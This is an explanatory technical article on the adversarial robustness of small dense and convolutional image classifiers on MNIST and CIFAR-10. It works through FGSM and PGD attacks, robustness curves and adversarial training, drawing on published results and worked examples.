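# Adversarial robustness of small dense and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under FGSM and PGD attacks

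## The datasets, the networks and the two attacks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, classes making such pictures as an "evasion attack", in which the attacker changes only the input and not the trained model. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps returning the right label under such attacks.

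Robustness is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy because it concerns the worst case, and sampling mostly finds typical cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search may do far better, and the two attacks described below, FGSM and PGD, both search for failures deliberately.

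### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28×28 pixels, with values from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). The digits were originally scanned in pure black and white. Shrinking them to fit a 20×20 box produced greys only at the edges of the strokes, so most pixels are still at or near one end of the scale. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so an experimenter who attacks only the first thousand to save time will probably overestimate a network's robustness.

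CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images in each class: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 32×32 pixels with red, green and blue values, or 3,072 numbers in total, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. Photographs also have many middle tones, which MNIST images mostly lack.

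Experimenters usually divide all these values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. Every attack strength below uses that scale.

### A small dense network and a small convolutional one

In a dense network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function (today most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero). One of the networks that LeCun and colleagues list for MNIST has two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units.

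The early layers of a convolutional network (CNN) instead slide small filters across the picture, applying the same few weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical stroke will do so anywhere in the picture. Inkawhich (2018) attacks a typical small CNN in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library. The table lists the layers of both networks and their parameter counts, including weights and biases.

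| Network | Layer | Values passed on | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 300 units | 300 | 235,500 |
| | 100 units | 100 | 30,100 |
| | 10 outputs | 10 | 1,010 |
| | **Total** | | **266,610** |
| Convolutional | 32 filters, 3×3 | 26×26×32 | 320 |
| | 64 filters, 3×3 | 24×24×64 | 18,496 |
| | Max-pooling (keeps the largest of each 2×2 block) | 12×12×64 | 0 |
| | 128 dense units | 128 | 1,179,776 |
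| | 10 outputs | 10 | 1,290 |
| | **Total** | | **1,199,882** |

More than 98% of the convolutional network's parameters are in its one large dense layer, and its convolutional filters have 18,816. The dense network has more parameters on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because the input is about four times as long. On CIFAR-10 it has 953,010, nearly all in the first layer.

Both networks output ten scores, one per class, and predict the class with the highest score. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. FGSM and PGD hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image in a way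 that raises the loss.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Computing that gradient requires the weights, so both attacks assume a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the network. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST's reason for studying white-box attacks is that they show how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the network's answers. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse. The attacker here tries to cause any wrong label, not a particular one as in a targeted attack.

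The attacker may not change the picture freely. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then for every pixel i

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where ε is the attack strength. All pixels may change at once, each by up to ε. On a colour image the bound applies separately to the red, green and blue values. In geometric terms the permitted pictures fill a box with sides of length 2ε centred on the original, and the literature calls this an ℓ∞ bound.

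How recognisable an image remains to people at a given ε depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They concede that such bounds on the noise poorly match what real attackers do. But they argue that the bounds are precise enough to test against, and that a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

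Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so the attack ends with clipping, which sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This matters a good deal on MNIST because a blank background pixel is already 0, so the attacker can only increase its value.

The value of ε depends on the pixel scale. Some papers write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and mean 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks also take rescaled inputs. Inkawhich's tutorial subtracts 0.1307 from every pixel and divides the result by 0.3081, so its code undoes this rescaling before adding ε and redoes it afterwards. If it added 0.3 to the rescaled values, the original pixels would change by only about 0.09.

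### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on image x with true label y, and g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ the loss rises by roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

With each δᵢ confined between −ε and ε, the largest possible sum comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. That gives the attack:

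x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)))

Here ∇ₓL is just g again, and sign returns +1, −1 or, for a gradient of exactly zero, 0. In steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for its true label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the signs.
4. Add ε to each pixel with a positive sign and subtract ε from each pixel with a negative one.
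5. Clip to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Classify the result.

The same sum explains why small changes can have a large effect. If the gradients have average size m over n pixels, the predicted rise in the loss is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. For a two-class linear model (logistic regression), the step is exactly the worst permitted change, ignoring clipping. For a network with hidden layers, the step is an estimate based on the slope at one point, which is good if the loss is nearly linear across the box but may be poor if it curves.

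### PGD: many steps

Projected gradient descent deals with the bending by moving a short way, computing the gradient again, and moving on. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard also uses only signs:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading because the attack increases the loss, so it is descent only on the negated loss. Cevher (2024), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and notes that practitioners use repeated FGSM steps instead of the textbook method, which follows the gradient itself rather than its sign.

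Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, carries out the procedure as follows.

1. Add to each pixel a random number between −ε and ε, and clip.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Clip to the range from 0 to 1.
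6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps, then classify the last image.

Because of the sign, each step moves a pixel by α before clipping, however steep the loss is. Mądry and colleagues use the sign because this makes the step size simpler to choose. The step size and the number of steps together limit how far a pixel can travel. The library's defaults are ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps, so a pixel can travel up to 20/255, more than the full width of its permitted range, 16/255. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues take 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A pixel can then travel 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge of its range from the middle but not to cross from one edge to the other. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether the attack succeeds more often with twice as many steps, which would show that the original number was too small.

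The random start in step 1 matters because the slope at the original image can be misleading. A restart repeats the procedure from a fresh random point, and the image counts as broken if any run produces a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more starting points work well. PGD takes more computing time than FGSM, which needs one gradient per image. With 40 steps and 20 restarts, PGD needs 800.

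### Both attacks by hand

This example uses a three-pixel image, x = (0.20, 0.95, 0.50), with ε = 0.10 and invented gradients. The gradient at the original image is (0.80, 0.30, −0.02).

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, (+, +, −), and produces (0.30, 1.05, 0.40), which clipping changes to (0.30, 1.00, 0.40). The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is one-fortieth as large.

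For PGD, we use α = 0.06 and omit the random start to keep the arithmetic short. The first step changes the input and therefore the gradient, which we assume is now (0.50, 0.20, 0.40).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Permitted by ε | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Step 1: move by α | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Return to within ε | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
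| Clip | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Step 2: move by α | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Return to within ε | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Clip | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The attacks match on the first two pixels but differ on the third. FGSM lowered the third pixel by the full 0.10 based on a small gradient, which had changed sign by the time PGD computed its second gradient. PGD's second step therefore reversed its first, and a third step with the same signs as the second would raise the pixel to 0.56.

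### From attacked images to a robustness curve

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack at a stated ε. Images it misclassified before the attack also count as wrong. True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change.

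A compact way to write true robust accuracy uses the minimal adversarial distance d(x), the smallest ε at which some change to image x produces a wrong label, with d(x) = 0 if the label is wrong already. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, slightly simplified, true robust accuracy at strength ε is

R(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images)

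No practical attack computes d(x) exactly. An attack that succeeds at strength ε finds a misclassified point in the box, so d(x) is at most ε. If the attack fails, such a point may still exist where it did not search. Suppose a network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 images correctly and PGD breaks 4,000 of those 9,900. Accuracy under attack is then 59%, and true robust accuracy is at most 59%. Adding better attacks, more steps or more restarts can lower this bound but never raise it, provided an image counts as broken whenever any attempt breaks it.

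A robustness curve plots accuracy against ε. Göpfert (2019) proposed the term in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* so that the analysis would not depend on one choice of ε. The choice matters because two networks' curves can cross, in which case their ranking depends on ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 conference papers on robustness gave results for only one ε.

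True accuracy under attack can never rise as ε grows, because the box of allowed perturbations for a small ε lies inside the box for a larger one. Measured accuracy can still rise, because FGSM always moves the full distance and at ε = 0.3 may step past a misclassified input that it would have reached at 0.1. Carlini and colleagues treat any such rise as a sign of a flawed attack.

### Why the curve must collapse by ε = 0.5

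True robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, the right-hand end of the curve, can be bounded without an experiment. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey rectangle. The network gives that rectangle a single label, which is wrong for every image from the other nine classes. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%. On MNIST the limit is about 11%, because the digit 1 is slightly more common than the others.

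Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a published accuracy at ε = 0.7. It can also be used to check any experiment, since a measured accuracy well above chance at ε = 0.5 means that the attack has failed. FGSM can easily fail at this ε because it moves each pixel by 0.5 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the result is grey only if every pixel happens to move toward the middle of its range.

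The argument also implies that if a network has 98% clean accuracy, its accuracy must drop below 49% at some ε no greater than 0.5.

A useful comparison needs an intermediate attack strength, because every network looks robust when ε is tiny and none is when ε is near 0.5. One candidate is the half-accuracy strength, the ε at which accuracy has dropped to half its clean value. Measuring it with FGSM takes little computation, but a network may withstand FGSM only because its gradients are a poor guide to the perturbations that cause misclassification, a problem called gradient masking. PGD takes many times more computation and still doesn't give certainty. The dense and convolutional networks in the table above differ in parameter count by a factor of 4.5 as well as in kind, so a gap between their robustness curves would not by itself show that the convolutions caused it.

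## The first experiments with a single gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues devised FGSM to test whether adversarial examples arise because networks are too close to linear. If they do, one step along the signs of a single gradient should make a network misclassify most images. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting, and had found adversarial examples by running a slow optimisation for each image.

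### Error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most of the networks attacked in these experiments were maxout networks. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) describes a dense version for MNIST with two maxout layers and a clean error of 0.94%. The paper's best CIFAR-10 version had three convolutional maxout layers and one dense maxout layer, with a clean error of 11.68%.

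The table gives the error rates under FGSM. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its wrong answer, averaged over its mistakes.

| Network | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten classes (softmax) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Dense maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

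Goodfellow and colleagues justify ε = 0.25 by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly binary. A blank pixel can rise to 0.25 and an inked one can fall to 0.75, so there is still a clear gap between them.

The CIFAR-10 ε of 0.1 is on a different scale because the images had gone through contrast normalisation and whitening, which mixes an image's pixel values so that neighbouring values are no longer correlated. The resulting values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Equal steps in whitened values correspond to unequal steps in the original pixels, so no single ε on the 0-to-1 scale matches this 0.1, and it cannot be compared directly with the 8/255 used in later work.

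These high error rates are also not specific to one training run. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random seed, had an error rate of 91.1% at ε = 0.25 when the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient, and 87.9% when it used only one member's.

With one ε per dataset, though, the results show only that accuracy had already collapsed by that point. Inkawhich ran FGSM on the small MNIST CNN described earlier at seven strengths:

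| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

The network's accuracy falls to 49.4%, half its clean accuracy, at a perturbation size between 0.20 and 0.25. Increasing the perturbation size from 0 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while increasing it from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers accuracy by 23. The shape of this curve is easiest to explain for a linear classifier, where a short calculation gives the whole curve.

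### Why one step suffices for a linear classifier

Take a classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, that computes a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin of an image is its score multiplied by its true label y. It is positive when the prediction is right.

As in the derivation of FGSM, the worst change moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. It lowers the margin by

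ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the usual notation for the sum of absolute weights. Cevher gets the same result from the theory of dual norms, with the vector of signs as the change that attains it.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst change in a single step. The loss depends on the image only through the margin and falls as the margin grows, so its gradient is always a negative multiple of y·w. The size of the multiple varies between images, but it has no effect because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. The gradient after this step would have the same signs, so further PGD steps would not improve the attack.

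The prediction flips once ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the margin. For a correctly classified image, the minimal adversarial distance is therefore

d(x) = margin ÷ ‖w‖₁

Suppose the weights are (2, −1.5, 1, −0.5), so ‖w‖₁ = 5, and five correctly classified images have the invented margins below.

| Image | Margin | d(x) = margin ÷ 5 | Accuracy just above that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.06 | 80% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.10 | 60% |
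| C | 0.9 | 0.18 | 40% |
| D | 1.2 | 0.24 | 20% |
| E | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0% |

Accuracy drops below one half at ε = 0.18, the median of the five distances. Tripling E's margin would not change this threshold. The robustness curve falls fastest where the distances cluster.

Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack have distance zero. When they are included, accuracy can reach 50% and half of its clean value at different distances. Adding two such images to the five moves the 50% crossing to 0.10, the median of all seven distances. Accuracy still crosses half of its clean value at 0.18, the median over the correctly classified images alone.

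FGSM is still exact with clipping, because each pixel moves as far as it can in the harmful direction. But a blank MNIST pixel is already at its minimum, so it contributes nothing if the attack needs to decrease it. The true distance is then larger than the ratio in the formula.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the two-class case on real digits, using a logistic regression that distinguished threes from sevens with 1.6% error. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. For this model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the ε limit, so the remaining 1% is the true robust accuracy and not just an upper limit on it. To a human observer, the perturbation's pattern of signs did not look related to threes and sevens.

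### Ten classes

With ten classes there are nine ways to be wrong, and the best direction toward one wrong class is usually not the best toward another. Write zₖ for the score of class k, wₖ for its weights, pₖ for its probability and y for the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

the sum over all k ≠ y of pₖ(wₖ − wᵧ)

This is a blend of nine directions, each weighted by how probable the network already considers that class. FGSM takes the signs of the blend. The shortest route to an error instead heads for one class, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, worked out for linear classifiers:

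d(x) = the smallest value, over k ≠ y, of (zᵧ − zₖ) ÷ ‖wₖ − wᵧ‖₁

An invented example with three pixels and three classes shows how much the two can differ. The classifier gives the true class A a probability of 0.8 and classes B and C 0.1 each. The weight differences are (12, −4, 4) for B and (−4, 12, 4) for C.

1. The gradient is 0.1 × (12, −4, 4) + 0.1 × (−4, 12, 4) = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), so FGSM raises all three pixels.
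2. That step improves B's score relative to A's by (12 − 4 + 4)ε = 12ε, and C's by the same amount.
3. An attack aimed only at B would lower the second pixel and gain (12 + 4 + 4)ε = 20ε.
4. The gap to close is the logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.1, about 2.08. FGSM closes it at ε = 0.173 and the aimed attack at 0.104.

FGSM thus overstates the distance by two thirds, even though the classifier is linear. This error has little effect on the MNIST results at ε = 0.25, where the ten-class linear model misclassified 99.9% of the images anyway. It matters more near the attack strength at which accuracy falls to half, because many images there are close to being misclassified.

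### What FGSM measures on a nonlinear network

In a network with hidden layers, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input determines the perturbation, as the weights do in a linear model. This gradient differs between images and changes as the image is perturbed, but FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image.

The linear formula still gives a first-order estimate of the minimal adversarial distance:

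d(x) ≈ the smallest value, over k ≠ y, of (zᵧ − zₖ) ÷ ‖∇zₖ − ∇zᵧ‖₁

This estimate is the margin divided by the size of its gradient. Unlike the upper limit from a successful attack, it can be too large or too small, because the scores may change faster or slower farther from the image.

DeepFool uses the estimate to build an attack. It computes the ratio for every rival class, picks the smallest, and moves every pixel by that amount in the direction of the sign of the corresponding gradient. It repeats this from the new image until the predicted label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that this usually takes fewer than three rounds, which suggests that these networks' scores are close to linear over such short distances.

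They compared the resulting distances with those from FGSM on four networks. For FGSM, they used the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. For both methods, they divided the change by the image's largest pixel value, which is close to 1 on MNIST.

| Network | Clean error | DeepFool, mean distance | FGSM, ε for 90% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense (500 and 150 units) | 1.7% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
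| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 1% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (LeNet) | 22.6% | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (Network in Network) | 11.5% | 0.008 | 0.024 |

The FGSM figures are roughly two to three times as large, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues read as a sign that FGSM's perturbations are far from minimal. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the FGSM column gives the strength needed to fool nearly all the images, while the other column gives a mean. In the linear example, the five images have a mean distance of 0.19, but even a perfect attack needs an ε of 0.38 to fool 90% of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also note that on some datasets FGSM never reached 100% errors, however large they made ε, which is better evidence of its limits.

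Goodfellow and colleagues offered more direct evidence of near-linearity. They moved one image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten class scores against ε. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. The network used maxout units, which are piecewise linear, so some straight segments were bound to appear. The evidence for near-linearity is therefore the length of the segments, which the plot shows for only one image.

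### Random noise as a control

A network that fails under FGSM might fail under any change of the same size, so the error rate alone doesn't show that the gradient's direction matters. The natural control adds +ε or −ε to each pixel at random. This noise has the same maximum change per pixel as FGSM and, before clipping, the same L2 norm.

For a linear classifier, all n pixel changes under FGSM push the score the same way, whereas changes with random signs mostly cancel. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical effect of the random noise is smaller by a factor of √n, which is 28 for an MNIST image.

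*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference on small CNNs. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained one network per pair, each with six convolutional layers and about 1.3 million parameters. Mean test accuracy was 94%.

Their attack resembled FGSM but followed the gradient itself instead of its signs. For each correctly classified image, they tried 256 step lengths along this direction, up to a Euclidean length of 5 (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and kept the shortest that changed the predicted label. The attack succeeded on 70% to 99.8% of the test images, depending on the pair. Their table implies an average of about 90%, though their text gives 79%.

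For each image whose predicted label the attack had changed, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations and scaled them to a multiple of the attack perturbation's length. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if at least one of these changed its predicted label.

| Maximum length of noise, relative to the attack | Test images broken by any of 2,000 draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.26% in any of the 45 tasks |
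| 2 | 0.17% (median of nine tasks) |
| 5 | 2.57% (median of nine tasks) |
| 10 | 40.57% (median of nine tasks) |

At equal length, then, noise almost never finds the failures that one gradient finds. Sutton and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance D from an image with n values, a random point within radius R of the image crosses it with probability at most

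½(1 − D²/R²)^(n/2)

For CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) and noise ten times the attack's length, this probability is about one in ten million per draw. At that rate, 2,000 draws would break about 0.02% of the images, but the measured median is 41%. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 draws succeeded. The theorem accounts well for the first row of the table but not for the last.

Either the real boundaries bend or the gradient step overstated the distance to them, and probably both are true. If the boundary near the cat image were flat, 83 successes would mean it was at about a third of the distance the attack found. That fits with a single gradient step giving only an upper limit on the distance.

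Training on noisy images gave little protection against attack. After ordinary training, the dense maxout network had an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained it on images with random ±ε noise and got 86.2%, and with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε they got 90.4%. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but only against the same one-step attack. Sutton and colleagues also trained nine of their pairs with noise of up to 1.0 per pixel. Test accuracy fell by 5 to 21 percentage points, and in seven of the nine pairs the attack still caused the network to misclassify more than 92% of the images it otherwise classified correctly.

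The noise control needs only one extra pass through the network per image and no gradient, so it is worth running alongside FGSM at every ε. If FGSM lowers accuracy no more than random signs do, the gradients are probably at fault, and the network may be no more robust than any other.

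## Small convolutional networks of growing size under FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on FGSM images and tested it against FGSM. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD images as well, tested them against both attacks, and varied the networks' size. They used a small CNN on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. As far as they knew, no earlier network had stayed so accurate on these datasets under such a broad set of attacks.

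### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. No permitted change can fool a network whose worst-case loss is close to zero on every image. In practice the training program only estimates the maximum, using an attack such as PGD:

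1. Attack a batch of training images while holding the weights fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Discard the attacked images and make new ones next time.

With 40-step PGD, each update of the weights needs 41 gradient computations instead of one. With FGSM it needs two.

The second step treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses. If a single δ maximises L, the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ equals the gradient of L with that δ held fixed. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because max-pooling and ReLU units make the loss non-smooth and PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

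### MNIST: from 2 filters to 32

The smallest MNIST network had a convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4, and a dense layer of 64 units before the ten outputs. Max-pooling followed each convolutional layer. Mądry and colleagues doubled the numbers of filters and dense units four times, to 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units. Each doubling roughly quadruples the parameters in the dense layer, which grow from 12,608 to 3.2 million.

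They trained every size on clean, FGSM and PGD images, with ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01, and published the results only as a graph. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), Ye, Xu and colleagues repeated the clean and PGD training with the same layers and attack settings, and reported the numerical results.

| Width | Filters | Dense units | Clean training: clean accuracy | Clean training: under PGD | PGD training: clean accuracy | PGD training: under PGD |
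|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 64 | 98.25% | 0% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 128 | 98.72% | 0% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 4 | 8, 16 | 256 | 99.07% | 0% | 98.15% | 91.38% |
| 8 | 16, 32 | 512 | 99.20% | 0% | 98.85% | 93.51% |
| 16 | 32, 64 | 1,024 | 99.31% | 0% | 99.02% | 94.65% |

After clean training, networks of every width misclassified every attacked image. After PGD training, nearly all the improvement in accuracy under attack came between widths 2 and 4, and a further fourfold increase in width added only 3.3 percentage points. The two smallest networks failed completely. They scored 11.35%, the same as a network that labels every image 1, because 1s make up that share of the test set.

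FGSM reduced the accuracy of the cleanly trained networks less than PGD did. Mądry and colleagues found that wider ones withstood FGSM better, especially at smaller ε, but at ε = 0.3 it still cut the accuracy of their largest cleanly trained network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Training on FGSM images at this ε harmed clean accuracy and gave no protection against PGD.

### Why the smallest networks learned nothing

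Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to limited capacity. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than a clean one because it has to separate the boxes around the data points, not just the points themselves. They argued that a small network can't represent such a boundary, so training it to be robust lowers its clean accuracy.

The formula contains no term for clean images, so a network that ignores its input can have a lower loss than one that is accurate but fragile. A network that gives every digit a probability of one tenth has a loss of log 10, about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. If an attack can push an accurate network's probability for the true digit down to 1%, that network's loss is 4.6.

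Ye and colleagues found evidence against the capacity explanation. They started PGD training with a width-8 network and removed whole filters during training until its width was 1. The resulting network reached 97.31% clean accuracy and 92.16% under PGD. A network of the smallest size can therefore be robust, even though ordinary PGD training had failed to produce one.

They also trained the smallest network from scratch ten times with each combination of seven weight initialisations and three optimisers. In 19 of the 21 combinations, average accuracy stayed at 11.35%. But with the Adam optimiser and uniformly distributed initial weights, the ten runs averaged 78.86% clean accuracy and 70.47% under PGD. If failed runs score 11.35%, at least eight of the ten must have succeeded, because seven perfect runs and three failures would average only 73.4%. Ye and colleagues concluded that training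 a small robust network from scratch is extremely difficult, but their results suggest that it is fairly easy with some choices of initial weights and optimiser.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how training gets stuck. Their simplest example has one weight θ, one pixel x with value 1, and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attack, training makes θ negative to lower the loss. When θ is negative, the attacker raises the loss most by lowering the pixel by ε.

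- At ε = 0.6 the pixel falls to 0.4. A negative θ still helps, but the slope that moves θ away from zero is only 40% as steep as before.
- At ε = 1.2 the pixel falls to −0.2, and any negative θ now raises the loss. A positive θ raises it too, so the best weight is zero and the output no longer depends on the image.

Liu and colleagues proved that zero weights are also optimal for linear classifiers with three or more classes once ε is large enough. The proof doesn't extend to networks with hidden layers, but those usually start with weights near zero. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers measured smaller gradients early in training when ε was larger, and the CIFAR-10 networks' weights moved away from their starting values more slowly.

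Narrow networks also have a problem with dead units, which output zero for every image. An attack can't change the output of a dead unit, so adversarial training tends to produce more of them. If a whole layer dies, the layers after it receive the same input for every image and the layers before it receive no gradient, so training cannot recover. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens when a network is narrow and ε is large.

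They addressed this by raising ε gradually from zero during training. At ε = 0.4, networks of widths 2 and 4 failed to train with a constant ε but reached competitive accuracy with a gradual increase. Width 4 had been enough for Ye and colleagues at ε = 0.3, so the width at which training starts to work depends on both ε and the training method, and is not a minimum size for a robust network.

### CIFAR-10: small networks and wide ones

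Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10. At width 1, their network has convolutional layers of 6 and 16 filters and dense layers of 120 and 84 units. They used ε = 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255.

| Width | Clean accuracy: clean training | Clean accuracy: PGD training | Accuracy under PGD: clean training | Accuracy under PGD: PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.84% | 10.00% | 0.01% | 10.00% |
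| 2 | 78.41% | 55.03% | 0.07% | 33.29% |
| 4 | 83.36% | 65.01% | 0.19% | 36.30% |
| 8 | 85.12% | 72.80% | 0.55% | 37.67% |
| 16 | 87.22% | 74.91% | 0.93% | 38.65% |

The smallest network again gave every image the same label. Among the larger networks, clean accuracy rose by 20 points between widths 2 and 16, while accuracy under PGD rose by only 5. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, so much that the widest PGD-trained network classified clean images about as well as the narrowest cleanly trained one. All these figures may be slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose which stage of training to report.

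They also tried a residual network (ResNet), in which each block adds its input to its output. Their smallest version, at one-sixteenth of the standard width, did not fail, reaching 57.16% clean accuracy and 34.40% under PGD. Residual connections help gradients reach the early layers. Batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values), which this network used and the other one lacked, may do the same, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

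Mądry and colleagues had used residual networks from the start. They compared a standard ResNet with one with layers ten times as wide, with up to 640 filters, so neither was as small as the MNIST networks. They trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 at ε = 8/255 and also tested with 20 steps.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
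| Standard | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

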